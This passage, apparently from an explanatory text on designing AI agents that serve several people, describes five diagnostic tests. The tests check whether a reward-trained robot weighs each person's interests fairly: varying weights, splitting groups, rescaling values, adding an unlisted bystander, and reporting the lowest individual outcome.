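For the first test, the designer works out the switching points in advance, as with the garden and the shared key. At each weight, she records the person's value as the agent calculates it and how the person actually fares. With perfect optimisation, the calculated value can't fall as the weight rises, so a fall means training hasn't found the best policy. If the calculated value rises while the person does worse, the agent has the wrong values for that person, as the AI partner in the kitchen did.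 If nothing changes at any weight, the person's interests may not be affecting the reward at all. Nobody can set a language model's weights this way, but the tester can vary the stakes instead, using real tasks, several wordings and both orders of the options.

Splitting a group is a quick test because the people and their preferences stay the same. The designer lists one floor of the residence as two corridors, retrains the robot, and compares its behavior before and after.

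The rescaling test takes two runs. In the first, the designer multiplies one student's values by ten and divides that student's weight by ten. The behaviour should stay the same, and if it doesn't, some part of the program is probably capping or rescaling large values. In the second, the designer multiplies the values by ten but leaves the weight unchanged. If the behaviour still stays the same, either the student already had as much influence as possible, or the method ignores how much people have at stake. If the behaviour changes, the student's influence depends on the units used for the student's values, and the designer needs a reason for choosing those units.

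For the fourth test, the designer adds a student who uses the kitchen but appears in neither the reward nor the instructions. An unindexed list may protect her if her tastes resemble those already on it, but an indexed formula gives her no weight until somebody adds her. The designer should compare the results with a kitchen that has no robot, not with a robot that acts at random, as in the earlier bystander experiments. The designer also needs enough runs to tell a real loss from chance.

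The last test is to report the lowest result for any student, because a total or median can hide it. Suppose two robots each produce a total of 60 points for twelve students. The first leaves every student with 5 points, while the second leaves eleven students with 6 and the allergic student with −6. A report that gave only the median would make the second robot look better. The designer should add up each student's results over a month before looking for the lowest, since a student who loses one evening may gain the next.
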